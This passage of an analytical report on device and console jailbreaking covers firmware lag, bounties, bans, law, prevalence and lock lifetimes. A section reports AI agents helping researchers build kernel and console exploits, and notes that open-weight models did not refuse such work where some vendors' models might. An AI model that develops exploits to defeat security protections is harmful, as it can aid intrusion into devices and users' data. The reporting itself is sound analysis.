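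The best evidence on how many owners skip an update comes from the iPhone. Jay Freeman created Cydia, the unofficial app store that most early jailbreaks installed, and asked the analytics company Flurry to measure how many devices had it. The share climbed to 12%, dropped to 6% as soon as Apple released new firmware, and then climbed again (quoted in The Next Web, 2011). So about half of jailbreakers gave up the jailbreak, at least for a while, because they wanted Apple's new features.

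Sony has also put owners who stay on old firmware at a disadvantage. On the day Relapse came out, Sony blocked consoles with firmware below 14.00 from logging in to its online network, according to PlayGround.ru's *PS5 получила новый джейлбрейк для прошивок вплоть до 13.60*. The hackers released Relapse right afterwards, as they had promised. Owners then had to choose between the jailbreak and online play. In a smaller change in 2024, Sony removed an option that let owners download the licences for all their digital games at once, so that they could take the console offline and wait for a jailbreak. Wccftech quotes the modder Lance McDonald, who noticed the change and thought it would inconvenience only people waiting for a jailbreak.

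Anti-rollback fuses stop owners who have updated from returning to older software. They work well against software flaws, but only if the maker still controls the code that checks them. On early Switches, Nintendo's start-up software checks the fuses, and an owner can replace that software by using the boot ROM flaw.

Makers keep patching devices long after they could hope to restore the lock. Sony updated the PlayStation 3 again in 2026, almost twenty years after its launch. Video Games Chronicle's *The nearly 20-year-old PS3 just got another system update* suggests the update was meant to make jailbreaking harder.

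### New chips for new buyers

A hardware revision can't fix devices already sold, but it can protect most of those sold later. The Switch is the clearest case. In April 2018, Nintendo Life's *Hacker Praises Nintendo's Switch Security Efforts But Says Console Is Completely Compromised* quoted the hacker SciresM as saying that all current hardware was open to attack. SciresM also expected Nintendo to quietly move to a new chip.

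When the flaw was disclosed, Nintendo had sold almost 18 million Switch consoles, about 13% of the 141 million it had sold by spring 2024, according to The Outerhaven (2024). The share with the flaw is somewhat higher because Nintendo took a few months to start shipping corrected consoles. Still, more than four-fifths of buyers probably got a console that needed a modchip, rather than just a cable, to unlock.

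A hardware revision helps less if it comes late in a product's life or if the new chip is also flawed. Microsoft threw away thousands of chips to fix the first Xbox, and Steil's group broke the replacement two weeks after it reached shops.

### Fixes that need no full update

The traditional advice to jailbreakers is to refuse updates, and Apple now has two ways to make that less useful. One, available since iOS 26.1, is to send out small fixes, called Background Security Improvements, for parts such as the Safari browser. Afonin explains that these avoid a download of several gigabytes and shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. Owners can turn them off, though, so they work mainly on people who weren't trying to keep a flaw open.

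Phone owners can't refuse a fix that Apple makes on its own servers. Martin (2026), in *Jailbreak iOS 27*, relays a developer's account of a flaw on one of those servers that gave full administrator access to an iPhone 18 Pro Max. The developer's team kept the flaw secret to delay a fix, but Apple had apparently fixed it by October 2026, and the method stopped working for new modifications without any change to the phone. The developer called the result a semi-jailbreak because it could run an unofficial app store and some modifications but needed a lot of work to be stable. The exploit is unpublished and this is only one developer's account, but if it is accurate, refusing updates would not have helped, because the flaw was on Apple's server.

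### Paying for silence

Companies also offer bounties to people who report flaws privately. In September 2026 a hacker called Jordy reported two use-after-free flaws in the PlayStation 5 through HackerOne, a company that handles such payments. According to Parreno, HackerOne refused to pay because someone else had already reported the flaws, and Jordy announced that an exploit would soon be public. Relapse came out later that month and worked on firmware up to 13.60, the same limit Parreno had given for Jordy's exploit, so it probably used at least one of those flaws.

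A rule against paying twice for the same flaw is reasonable, because otherwise friends could take turns reporting it. But the rule leaves the second finder with no financial reason to stay quiet. Sony knew about the flaws and fixed them before Relapse came out, so it lost control only of consoles that had not yet updated.

A month later Sony did pay for a flaw in the PS5's hypervisor, giving Jordy $50,000, according to CriticalPixel's *Sony Pays $50,000 for PS5 Hypervisor Bug, Homebrew Fumes* (2026). People who had hoped to run Linux alongside *Grand Theft Auto VI* said the sale had ruined their plan. GRYOnline.pl's *Haker dostał od Sony 50 tys. dolarów za zgłoszenie luki w PS5* also describes jailbreakers' anger at losing an exploit before the game's release.

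The bounty was cheap for Sony, at about the price of 700 new games. Spyware companies pay millions of dollars for a complete set of iPhone flaws, and Sony can pay far less partly because console flaws have fewer rich buyers. But a bounty can't stop someone else from finding the same flaw and publishing it. Two groups independently found the flaw in the Switch's boot ROM, for example.

### Bans and remote disabling

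A maker that can't restore the lock can still block the device from its online services. In November 2009, Microsoft permanently banned large numbers of modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live. The consoles still worked offline, but according to Advanced Television's *Xbox pirates 'must buy new box'* (2009), owners needed to buy another one to play online again. The bans came in the same week as the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, one of the year's biggest online games.

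The digital-rights group EFF quotes Microsoft terms of service that let the company send software to a console to detect modifications and cut off the owner at its sole discretion. According to E-Commerce Times, some angry users wrote on Xbox forums that they had only fitted a cheaper hard drive or played backups of games they had bought. Forum moderators replied that this could be enough for a lifetime ban.

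The bans evidently did not deter everyone. TechRadar's *Microsoft bans modified Xbox users from playing* describes an earlier wave, when Xbox Live had 14 million members. By the 2009 wave, Xbox Live had more than 20 million members, and Microsoft still found many modified consoles to ban. Some banned owners shifted the loss to others by selling their consoles, and EFF noted how many appeared on eBay and Craigslist.

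Nintendo went further in May 2025 by changing its user agreement so that it could remotely disable the console of someone who pirated games, as Morris (2025) reports in *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?*. The Switch 2 came out the next month, and less than two weeks later Tom's Hardware reported the first bans in *After just 12 days, Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 console accounts*. The bans affected people who had used the MIG Flash, a cartridge that holds copies of Switch games. Many of them said they had copied only games they owned.

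These owners had not jailbroken anything, because the cartridge imitates a genuine one and the console keeps running approved software. Parreno (2025), in *Hacking Your Switch 2 Won't Brick Your Console*, and Notebookcheck both found that Nintendo had only blocked online services and that offline play still worked. But *Nintendo will take your Switch 2 offline forever* describes a YouTuber who reset a banned console to its factory settings and could no longer sign in to a Nintendo account, which left the console almost useless. The ban applied to the console, not the account, so the YouTuber could still move digital games to an older Switch. Such a ban also remains when the console is sold. Android Authority reports that a buyer saved $50 on a second-hand Switch 2 and found during setup that Nintendo had already banned it.

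Vendors can also ban owners by mistake. In September 2026, some Switch 2 owners with apparently clean histories got the same permanent-ban message. One had bought the console and games new from a large Japanese retailer two days earlier, according to Notebookcheck. A support agent blamed illegal software. GamesRadar+'s *Sudden wave of Switch 2 online bans* reports that another agent later admitted to a server fault, and that several owners found the ban gone after a restart. Nintendo had made no public statement.

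A ban leaves the jailbreak working but penalizes the owner, and the penalty has grown as games have moved from discs to downloads. In 2009 a banned Xbox 360 owner lost online play and perhaps a $50 subscription. Harper warns that someone who uses Relapse could lose the console's access to Sony's network and also their account, along with the games they bought digitally.

### What the law reaches

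The main US law against jailbreaking, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, bans getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. A console's firmware is itself copyrighted, so the ban can apply to an owner who never copies a game. A separate part of the section bans making or distributing tools for getting around these measures.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on bypassing locks, but not from the ban on tools for doing so. Phones have had an exemption since 2010. Hawking lists smart TVs, voice assistants and routers as also covered. Console owners may bypass the lock only to repair or replace the disc drive, and must restore the protection afterwards. The Librarian refused a general exemption for consoles in 2012, largely because console jailbreaks were linked to copied games.

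Owners who jailbreak their devices at home face little risk of prosecution, because criminal penalties under the act require a wilful violation for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The exemption for phones doesn't seem to have mattered much, because iPhone jailbreaking became rarer in the years after it became legal, while people kept jailbreaking consoles.

Makers have instead gone after the people who publish or sell a method. Sony sued George Hotz in January 2011, days after he published the PlayStation 3's signing key, accusing him of computer fraud, copyright infringement and violating section 1201. A federal judge in San Francisco ordered Hotz to stop distributing the key and to hand over computer equipment. The court also let Sony seek records about people who had visited his website. The two sides settled at the end of March, and Hotz accepted a permanent ban on breaking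 the protection of Sony's products, but Sony could not recall the key. Because of the settlement, no court decided whether publishing it was illegal.

Gary Bowser's punishment was much harsher. He ran websites that advertised modchips and other devices from Team Xecuter, the group behind the first modchips for the revised Switch. Police arrested him in the Dominican Republic in September 2020, and he pleaded guilty in October 2021. A judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison in February 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Public voice and principal salesperson for notorious videogame piracy group sentenced*. He also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution, and a separate civil settlement added $10 million, according to TechSpot. Bowser told the court that the job had paid $1,000 a month, and at that wage he would need about 1,200 years to earn the $14.5 million.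 Hitmarker reports that Nintendo gets 25 to 30% of his income.

Prosecutors estimated that the group had cost game companies more than $65 million. They asked for five years in prison, partly as a warning to others (TorrentFreak, 2022). The defence asked for 19 months and argued that Bowser was not the mastermind. Two other people named in the indictment, one French and one Chinese, were not in custody when the judge sentenced Bowser. Despite the prosecution, hobbyists were publishing similar modchip software for free by 2023.

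Nintendo has kept suing sellers. It won $2 million from an American distributor of the MIG Switch in September 2025, and a year later a court in The Hague ordered a Dutch web seller to stop offering the device. Nintendo Life's *Nintendo Wins Court Case Ruling The Sale Of Switch "Circumvention Devices" Unlawful* (2026) notes that the same court had ruled against sellers of a similar cartridge in 2010. The Dutch seller never handled the goods, which shipped directly from Asia to customers, so Nintendo can close a shop like this without affecting the manufacturer. In Japan, police arrested a man for selling modified second-hand Switches at about $180 each. His fine was thousands of times smaller than Bowser's debt, and PC Gamer's *Nintendo take first Japanese Switch modder to court* attributes the difference to the small scale of his business.

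Lawsuits probably reduce the number of jailbroken consoles, because owners who can't solder depend on sellers. A free program that works with a cable is much harder to suppress.

### How many owners jailbroke?

Nobody has a census of jailbroken devices. The iPhone figures come mostly from Freeman, as reported in two Next Web articles, one from 2011 and *Popular jailbreak software Cydia hits 14m monthly users on iOS 6* (2013). Help Net Security's *Why rooting and jailbreaking make you a target* reports a recent estimate from the security company Zimperium. For consoles, the closest thing to a count is a press estimate of Microsoft's 2009 bans, which appears in Digital Trends' *Microsoft Barring Modded Xboxes from Xbox Live*.

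| Devices | Date | Count | Approximate share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone and iPod touch | August 2009 | 4 million Cydia users | 10% of users | The Next Web |
| iPhone, iPad and iPod touch | around 2010 | not given | 6 to 12% of devices | Flurry, in The Next Web |
| iPhone, iPad and iPod touch | March 2013 | 23 million monthly Cydia users | 5% of devices ever sold | The Next Web |
| iPhone and iPad | 2025 | not given | 0.04% (1 in 2,500) | Zimperium, in Help Net Security |
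| Xbox 360 | November 2009 | 600,000 to 1 million banned | 2 to 3% of consoles sold | Digital Trends |

The shares for March 2013 and the Xbox 360 use the makers' sales totals, which were about 500 million Apple devices by January 2013 and 30 million consoles by May 2009. Many of those Apple devices were no longer in use in 2013, so the share of devices still in use that had Cydia must have been higher than 5%.

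Freeman could count the devices that contacted Cydia, which is better than a survey. But the count missed anyone who didn't use Cydia, and Freeman told a conference that tracking the total number of jailbroken devices was difficult. Freeman also ran a business that benefited from looking popular. The 2013 figure is probably near a peak, because a popular jailbreak had come out a month earlier and some of its users were just curious. MacStories' *Companies Considering Cydia As Advertising Platform* gives another estimate based on Freeman's numbers, a share of about 9%, which fits Flurry's range.

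Zimperium's 0.04% is probably too low. It covers only devices that the company's customers protect, and those customers are largely employers, who tend to forbid jailbreaking. Some jailbreaks also hide from security software. But even if the true share among all owners were ten times higher, it would be 0.4%, a small fraction of the share around 2010.

The Xbox figure is weaker evidence. Microsoft rejected the estimate of one million and told The Register only that it had banned "a small percentage" of more than 20 million members. The bans missed modified consoles that never went online. They also included many consoles with only an altered disc drive, which is not strictly a jailbreak.

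Nobody appears to have published a count of modified Switch or PlayStation 5 consoles. Owners of the 18 million early Switch units could have used a cable to exploit the flaw, but most of them may never have heard of it.

### Why most owners stay locked in

Ease of use makes a large difference. JailbreakMe, which worked from a web page, reached 1.4 million devices in its first nine days in 2011. The iOS 6 jailbreak of 2013 spread much faster, opening 5.15 million iPhones in its first four days, not counting other devices, according to iClarified's *Evasi0n Jailbreaks Nearly 7 Million Devices in 4 Days* (2013). Demand can build up while a lock holds and then appear all at once, and owners had waited more than four months for a new jailbreak. Freeman's audience had also grown.

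A method that requires soldering attracts fewer people, but owners can pay someone else to do it. Around 2009 some shops modified an Xbox for about $100, less than the price of two new games, so a frequent pirate soon made the money back. Microsoft tried to reverse this calculation with its $600 target for the Xbox One. Switch modchips have to be soldered to the main circuit board and, as Nintendo warns its customers, void the warranty.

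People also worry about the consequences of jailbreaking. In 2015, malware called KeyRaider stole more than 225,000 Apple account logins from jailbroken iPhones, mostly in China. Trend Micro traced it to websites and pirated apps for such phones. Console owners risk a ban, and a soldering mistake can ruin the device. Infosecurity Magazine's *Rooted Devices 250 Times More Vulnerable to Compromise* attributes the decline in modified phones to tighter security and to makers adding the customization options that owners used to get by jailbreaking. If that is right, many owners stopped wanting a jailbreak at about the time it became hard to get.

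Sony may be about to test the opposite case with its plan to stop selling new games on disc. Corsetti describes people who had never considered modifying a console becoming curious about it after the announcement. Many wanted to keep copies of games they had paid for. But owners with all-digital libraries also have more to lose if Sony bans them, so the plan increases the risk of jailbreaking as well as its appeal.

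## Does AI shorten the time to a break?

In 2026, security researchers used AI models to find flaws in Apple's and Nintendo's newest devices. One team got past a new Apple defence in six days, and a developer jailbroke the Switch 2 in about two weeks. AI very probably sped up both breaks, but it has helped ordinary owners much less. Of the breaks in the table, only the Switch 2 jailbreak came with code that owners could run, and Nintendo fixed the most important flaw it used within about a month.

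| Target | Who | AI used | What people did | Time | What owners got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac with M5 chip | Calif | Mythos Preview | helped get past the newest defence | 25 April to 1 May 2026 | no tool |
| The same Mac flaws again | Matt Suiche | Kimi K3 | reviewed the work and gave hints | 5 days, unfinished | no tool |
| Switch 2 | Sammy Hajhamid | Codex | chose what to attack | about 2 weeks | working code |
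| iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone Duo | Calif | several models, some from Anthropic | unclear | unclear | videos |
| iPhone in Lockdown Mode | Calif | unclear | unclear | unclear | a video |

### Apple's M5 in six days

The best-documented case involves a Mac. Mac owners can already run software that Apple hasn't approved, so the case was not a jailbreak. But the M5 chip in recent Macs has the same defence as the iPhone 17, Memory Integrity Enforcement, which stops a program from using memory it isn't allowed to access.

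Calif, a small security company, had been exploring whether AI could help build exploits that work against this defence. Calif writes that Bruce Dang found two flaws in the Mac's kernel on 25 April 2026, more or less by accident. Dion Blazakis joined the company two days later, and Josh Maine built the tools. By 1 May they had a working exploit that let an ordinary user's program take full control of the system.

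The team used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to find the flaws and develop the exploit. According to Calif, the model found the flaws quickly because they were of familiar types. Apple's defence was new, so getting past it still took human expertise.

Comparing the five years Apple spent building the defence with the six days exaggerates the result. Apple's work protects the whole kernel against many flaws at once, while Calif's exploit depends on two mistakes that Apple can fix. The six days also exclude the preparation. The title of Calif's conference talk about the exploit, linked from Suiche's *Calif MIE, Part I* (2026), includes the phrase "building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities".

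Nobody ran the same search without AI, so we don't know how much time the model saved. Apple had introduced the defence in September 2025, and Calif knew of no earlier public exploit that beat it on a Mac. That is consistent with AI having helped a great deal, though a spyware company could have had such an exploit and kept it secret.

### The same flaws with less human help

In July, Calif turned its exploit into a public challenge in which anyone could start from the known flaws and try to take full control of the latest version of macOS. Dang publicly invited the security researcher Matt Suiche to try it with an AI agent.

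Suiche's agent ran on Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agent worked for 43 active hours over five days and wrote its own account of the attempt. It found ways to change the kernel's memory and read parts of it, but never gained full control. It spent two days looking for a memory address that the system changes at every restart. Finding the address depended partly on luck, and by its own account the agent was slow to accept that it might have to keep restarting the system.

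Suiche left the technical choices to the agent and acted as a reviewer, telling it when it had reached a dead end and suggesting it look at the crash logs. Most owners could not have given even that guidance.

The agent describes the remaining work as "boring", but an agent's description of its own unfinished work is weak evidence. The agent may have had worse conditions than Calif, because it attacked a simulated Mac, whose memory held less of the leftover data it needed than a busy real Mac's would have. The two attempts also used different models and macOS versions, so we can't compare them to determine exactly how much Calif's experts contributed. Still, Calif's team found the flaws and finished the exploit in six days, while the agent started with the flaws already identified and did not finish in five. That fits Calif's view that the hard part still needed people.

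### The Switch 2

In *jailbreaking the switch 2*, Hajhamid (2026) describes first trying to leave the whole jailbreak to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Hajhamid connected Codex to a Switch 2 and an original Switch so that it could press the controller buttons and see the screen. When the Switch 2 crashed, a device made for flicking light switches pressed its power button.

Codex did not reach Hajhamid's first goal, which was to run unapproved code inside an app. It attacked the web browser and got partway in through a known flaw, but the browser's defences blocked the next steps. An earlier Switch 2 hacker had avoided the browser, which Notebookcheck called nearly impenetrable.

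Hajhamid's idea was to attack a game made for the first Switch, since older games were less likely to have the newer defences. Hackers could also read those games' code, because they had broken the first Switch's chain of trust. So the boot ROM flaw of 2018, which Nintendo had long since removed from new consoles, helped someone break the next console eight years later.

Hajhamid chose *SmileBASIC 4*, an app for learning to program, because hackers had already broken a version of it on an older Nintendo console. Codex found a flaw in the app and developed a way to exploit it. The next step was to break into the console's system software. In most sessions, Codex concentrated on the parts that handle sound and local wireless play, while Hajhamid looked at the part that handles files, which was probably similar to the first Switch's.

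The jailbreak took about two weeks of substantial effort. Codex completed one part by itself in a day, but that part was a modification that added new characters to *Mario Kart World*, made after the lock was already open.

Hajhamid published the code on 18 October 2026. It worked on firmware 23.0.1, the newest at the time, so it had no firmware lag, unlike all the main PlayStation 5 jailbreaks. However, it gave owners less than a full jailbreak. It could not run copied games (Parreno, 2026, *Nintendo's Switch 2 Console Has Been Jailbroken In Record Time*), and owners lose it whenever they switch the console off (Harper, 2026, *Nintendo Switch 2 Defenses Shattered By First Jailbreak Without A Modchip*).

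Nintendo reacted before it had a patch. Doolan (2026) reported on 23 October in *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* that the company appeared to have removed *SmileBASIC* from sale. Owners who didn't already have the app could presumably no longer buy it.

Harper's headline suggests that someone had already jailbroken the Switch 2 with a modchip. There seems to be no public record of this, and Hajhamid knew of no earlier jailbreak of this kind. Harper may have been thinking of modchips for the first Switch. Earlier exploits on the Switch 2 did much less. One appeared a day after launch, but it only displayed a checkerboard pattern and had no practical use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers discover Nintendo Switch 2 exploit one day after launch*.

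The "record time" in Parreno's headline is also doubtful. AI may well have shortened Hajhamid's two weeks of work, but the Switch 2's lock had lasted sixteen months from the console's release. The first Switch's boot ROM flaw became public after thirteen months and gave owners far more control.

### The iPhone demonstrations

On 16 October, at the Hexacon conference in Paris, Calif showed an untethered jailbreak of an iPhone 18 Pro running iOS 27.0.1, then the newest public version. AppleBülteni's *Calif, iPhone Duo’da iOS 27.1 jailbreak’ini satış günü gösterdi* (2026) describes how the phone restarted on stage, opened with its normal passcode and was still jailbroken. The last public jailbreak for current firmware had come out in 2020.

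A week later, Calif jailbroke the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, within hours after it went on sale. If a laboratory demonstration counts as a break, the Duo's lock lasted a few hours. But Calif had jailbroken a closely related system the week before, so those hours probably measure how quickly the team could adapt its work to a new phone.

The Duo jailbreak still beat a serious defence. Martin (2026), in *L'iPhone Duo déjà jailbreaké sous iOS 27.1 !*, reports that it combined two flaws, one of which bypassed the monitor that protects the iPhone's memory tables. The same kind of barrier stops the hobbyists' Dopamine jailbreak on newer iPhones.

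It is hard to say how much AI contributed. WinFuture reports that Calif used AI models, including some from Anthropic, to study Apple's software and look for flaws, but that the team didn't say exactly which models. Calif's own post from the day of the conference, *iPhone* (2026), consists of four demonstrations and doesn't mention AI.

On 3 November, Calif posted a video of an exploit on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, a stricter setting that Apple offers to people at high risk, such as journalists and politicians. The phone was running an older version of iOS when Calif broke into it, and the exploit survived an update to iOS 27.2. Calif's Stefan Esser said the update left one flaw in place because Calif hadn't yet sent Apple the details (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*).

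A jailbreak that survives updates could matter to owners, who normally have to choose between keeping a jailbreak and installing updates. They could do both, at least until Apple fixed the remaining flaw. But nobody outside the team could check how well this one worked. *Known flaws exploited on older iOS and Android* (2026) notes that by 8 November Calif had released no technical details and Apple had not responded. It was also unclear whether the exploit would work on a phone that already had iOS 27.2.

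None of these demonstrations came with a tool for owners. Calif said in October it would release everything "in due time", but Esser said the company might publish a proof of concept and had no plans for a user tool. On 15 October, the day before the conference, iClarified (2026) still listed no public jailbreak for the iPhone 16 and 17.

### What is still a guess

The evidence that AI makes experts faster is fairly strong, even without a controlled comparison. Calif also lists two exploits from August 2026 that gave full remote control of a Mac, both built in four hours. Calif reported these times itself, and it sells AI security services, so it has a reason to make AI look powerful. But Hajhamid independently used a different AI system to break a different company's device, and published the code.

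It is much less certain that AI explains the faster PlayStation 5 breaks. Hawking raised the possibility after the firmware lag had fallen from about ten months in 2022 to thirteen days for Relapse. But the lag had already fallen to about half a year by May 2025, well before the models that Calif used. There are other explanations too. Leaked keys and Sony's plan to stop selling games on disc both drew attention to the console, and at least two people had reported the same flaws to Sony before Relapse came out. Five breaks are too few to separate these causes.

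There is even less evidence that a novice can now break a lock with AI. People did the least in Codex's first try at the Switch 2 and the Kimi K3 rerun, and both attempts fell short of their goals. The successful breaks involved people who knew what to attack or how to get past a defence. Two failures in 2026 don't rule out that a later model will succeed alone.

Novices may benefit indirectly, because they don't need to find a flaw if someone else publishes a tool. AI can help adapt an exploit from one device to another. In April 2026, a researcher at Calif described using Anthropic's Claude to take apart an exploit for the iPhone's browser and adjust it to work on a Mac. If hobbyists can do the same, a jailbreak for one phone or firmware version could reach others sooner.

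But someone still has to publish the first exploit. Many skilled iPhone hackers stopped publishing because flaws became worth a lot of money or because they took industry jobs, and AI doesn't remove either reason. A hacker who finds flaws faster can also sell them faster. Calif plans to report the flaws it finds to Apple, so its speed may strengthen the iPhone's lock.

### Makers can use AI too

A device maker can use the same models to search its own software for flaws, and its access to the original source code gives it an advantage over outsiders. Hajhamid had to look for an app whose code was readable, while Nintendo can give a model all of its system software before releasing it.

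There is some evidence that AI already helps close flaws. Apple's security notes for iOS 27 credit Calif, together with Claude and Anthropic Research, for reporting two flaws that could let an app crash the system. AppleBülteni says nothing links them to the iPhone 18 Pro jailbreak. Most of the flaws behind that jailbreak were gone in iOS 27.2, which Apple released ten days after the jailbreak was demonstrated in Paris. It isn't clear whether AI contributed to that speed.

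Hackers can also use patches to find flaws, by comparing the old software with the new to work out what the maker fixed. In March 2026, Calif did this with one of Apple's small background updates and recovered fixes that Apple had not disclosed. In April it published an AI's autonomous analysis of another flaw that Apple had already fixed.

An owner who has refused an update may be able to jailbreak the device through a flaw that the update fixes. AI could therefore reduce firmware lag even if makers patch every flaw promptly, because it might help hackers use each patch to build a jailbreak for the previous version within days. This would not help owners who install updates right away.

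A maker has to find mistakes in the boot ROM before it manufactures the chip. Nvidia might have noticed the missing length check that let owners into the first Switch if it had had a good enough model when it designed the processor. Future chips will probably have fewer mistakes of this kind, but makers can't correct the chips they have already sold. Calif makes a similar point about Memory Integrity Enforcement, which Apple designed before models like Mythos Preview existed. For some years, then, AI may help people open old devices more than it helps makers protect them.

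AI companies can also refuse to help with exploits. Suiche's agent writes that an Anthropic or OpenAI model would have stopped the Mac challenge at the first kernel crash log. That must be an exaggeration as a general rule, since Hajhamid used OpenAI's Codex throughout the Switch 2 jailbreak. Calif reportedly has access to an unreleased OpenAI model made for security work, which Rechsteiner says can produce some attacks within hours. If so, a company that reports flaws to Apple has one of the strongest tools, which the hobbyists who publish jailbreaks don't yet have.

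Such limits don't work on an open-weight model like Kimi K3, which did not refuse the task. They delay hobbyists only while open-weight models are clearly worse at this work.

### Where AI helps least

Every successful break in the table used software flaws. AI probably helps most with large programs such as browsers and kernels, which contain more mistakes than people have had time to find. It helps less with short, well-written code like the original Xbox One's boot ROM, because a model could read all of it quickly and still find nothing to exploit.

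Bliss, the glitching attack that finally broke that console, also needed physical work that a model can't do, including a huge number of restarts to find the right timing. If each restart took one second, a million of them would take eleven and a half days, however quickly a model analysed the results. Using several consoles at once would save time, but someone would have to buy and wire up each one.

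AI could still help with parts of this by writing the software that runs the equipment, looking for patterns in the chip's power use and suggesting which timing to try next, which might greatly reduce the number of restarts. Hajhamid's light-switch gadget shows that an agent can press a button on its own with very cheap equipment. Soldering tiny wires or replacing a damaged chip is much harder to automate.

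The cost to each owner would change even less. AI might help a researcher design a cheaper modchip, but every owner would still have to install one or pay someone to do it.

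## How long do locks last overall, and what explains the spread?

Of ten well-known consoles that Microsoft, Sony and Nintendo released between 2001 and 2025, hackers publicly broke half within 16 months of launch. A tool that worked on the newest firmware typically took about 45 months to appear, and four of the ten consoles have apparently never had one. People attribute the spread to the quality of the engineering, hackers' motives, the number of hackers who tried, and whether hobbyists had a legal way to run their own software. Ten cases are too few to separate these explanations, but they count against some simple answers.

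### Steil's table

Steil and Domke (2007) showed a table of twelve locked devices in *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hacker conference in Germany. For most of the devices, the table listed the security features, the time hackers had needed and their reason for trying. A pay-TV receiver had lasted three months, Nintendo's GameCube twelve months and the Apple TV two weeks. Only the PlayStation 3 was still unbroken.

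Steil argued that "Linux is inevitable". In *Playstation 3 Hacking*, which updates the table to 2010, Steil wrote that hackers had eventually broken every popular system that allowed only certain software. Better security seemed to help, but the PlayStation 3 had lasted far longer than its security alone would suggest. Steil's explanation was that hackers had little reason to attack it because Sony let owners install Linux. According to the transcript in Chaos Communication Congress' *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), Steil told makers to either support Linux or expect hackers to break the lock and run it anyway.

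The thesis that locks on popular devices are eventually broken is hard to disprove. "Eventually" has no deadline, so an unbroken lock never counts against it, and "popular" leaves out devices that nobody bothered to attack.

The table also mixes different kinds of break. Steil gave the iPhone one month in 2007 and eleven days in 2010, without saying which event either figure referred to. The PlayStation 3's figure changed from "not yet" to four years, and then to twelve months if counted from when Sony closed the console to Linux. One commenter on Steil's post objected that the first Xbox had lost its whole chain of trust, while the other consoles had flaws their makers could fix. News reports repeated such figures anyway. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* gave four years for the PlayStation 3, under a year for the Xbox 360 and one month for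 the Wii.

### Ten consoles on the same scale

In the table below, "first public break" means, for every console, that someone publicly showed or published a way to run unapproved code in the system that runs its games. Laboratory demonstrations count. The stricter measure is a public tool that let owners do this on the newest firmware. All times are in completed months, up to 5 December 2026.

| Console | Launch | First public break | Months | First public tool for current firmware | Months |
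|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | secret key published, May 2002 | 6 | modchips, mid-2002 | about 7 |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | hypervisor flaw shown, Dec 2006 | 13 | reset glitch, Aug 2011 | 69 |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | hypervisor opened, Jan 2010 | 38 | PSJailbreak, Aug 2010 | 45 |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | native code shown, Dec 2007 | 13 | saved-game exploit, Feb 2008 | 14 |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Linux shown, Dec 2015 | 25 | none known | over 156 |
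| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Bliss, Mar 2026 | 147 | none known | over 156 |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | boot ROM flaw, Apr 2018 | 13 | the same flaw | 13 |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | kernel exploit, Oct 2022 | 22 | none known | over 72 |
| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | none known | over 72 | none known | over 72 |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Hajhamid's jailbreak, Oct 2026 | 16 | the same jailbreak | 16 |

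Some of these figures differ from Steil's, most of all for the Wii, which Steil gave one month. marcan.st's *Console Hacking 2008* explains that early homebrew ran only in the sandboxed mode for GameCube games, where it could not use the Wii's own features. The first demonstration of unapproved code in the Wii's normal mode came at the December 2007 congress.

The Xbox 360's figure rises from 12 months to 13 when counted to the date the hacker showed code running, six weeks after first running it privately. The PlayStation 3's figure is 38 months, since Hotz's demonstration has to count if the PlayStation 4 demonstration does. The PlayStation 4 demonstration came from fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2015*, which accompanied a short talk showing Linux on the console.

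The definition excludes some breaks that would change the table a lot. The Switch 2 would get zero months if the definition counted its launch-day exploit, a harmless one that Racinowska, in *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1*, called a tiny crack in the surface. Counting Collateral Damage, an exploit that reached only the part of the Xbox that runs apps, would lower the Xbox One's figure from 147 months to 128 and list the Series X and S as broken after 44 months instead of unbroken.

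### Estimating a typical lifetime

The average is hard to calculate because nobody knows how long the lock on the Series X and S will last. Leaving these consoles out would make locks look weaker than they are, and so would counting them as broken today. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and they usually solve it with the Kaplan–Meier method.

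The method takes the breaks in order of how many months after release they happened. If *n* consoles are still unbroken just before a given month and hackers break *d* of them during it, the share that survives that month is 1 − *d*/*n*. The method then multiplies these monthly shares together. A console that nobody has broken counts among the *n* for as long as it has been on sale, then drops out without counting as a break.

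| Months since launch | Unbroken just before | Breaks | Share surviving | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 13 | 9 | 3 | 6/9 | 60% |
| 16 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 22 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 40% |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 30% |
| 38 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 20% |
| 147 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

After the Series X and S drop out at 72 months, only the Xbox One remains, and it was broken at 147 months. The fall to 0% therefore depends on a single console and doesn't mean that every lock fails within about twelve years.

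The median is 16 months, the point where the estimate reaches 50%. The estimate stays at exactly 50% until month 22, so any figure in between would be defensible. The corrections to Steil's figures for the first Xbox, the Wii and the Xbox 360 don't affect the median, because the same five consoles would have fallen by month 16 with the original numbers.

Ten consoles give only a rough estimate of the median, however. If they were a random sample of all popular consoles, each would have an even chance of being broken before the true median lifetime. The chance that at most one of the ten was broken before then is 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, and the chance that at most one lasted longer is the same. So we could be about 98% confident that the true median lies between the second-shortest lifetime and the second-longest, a range of 13 months to more than six years.

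### The stricter measure

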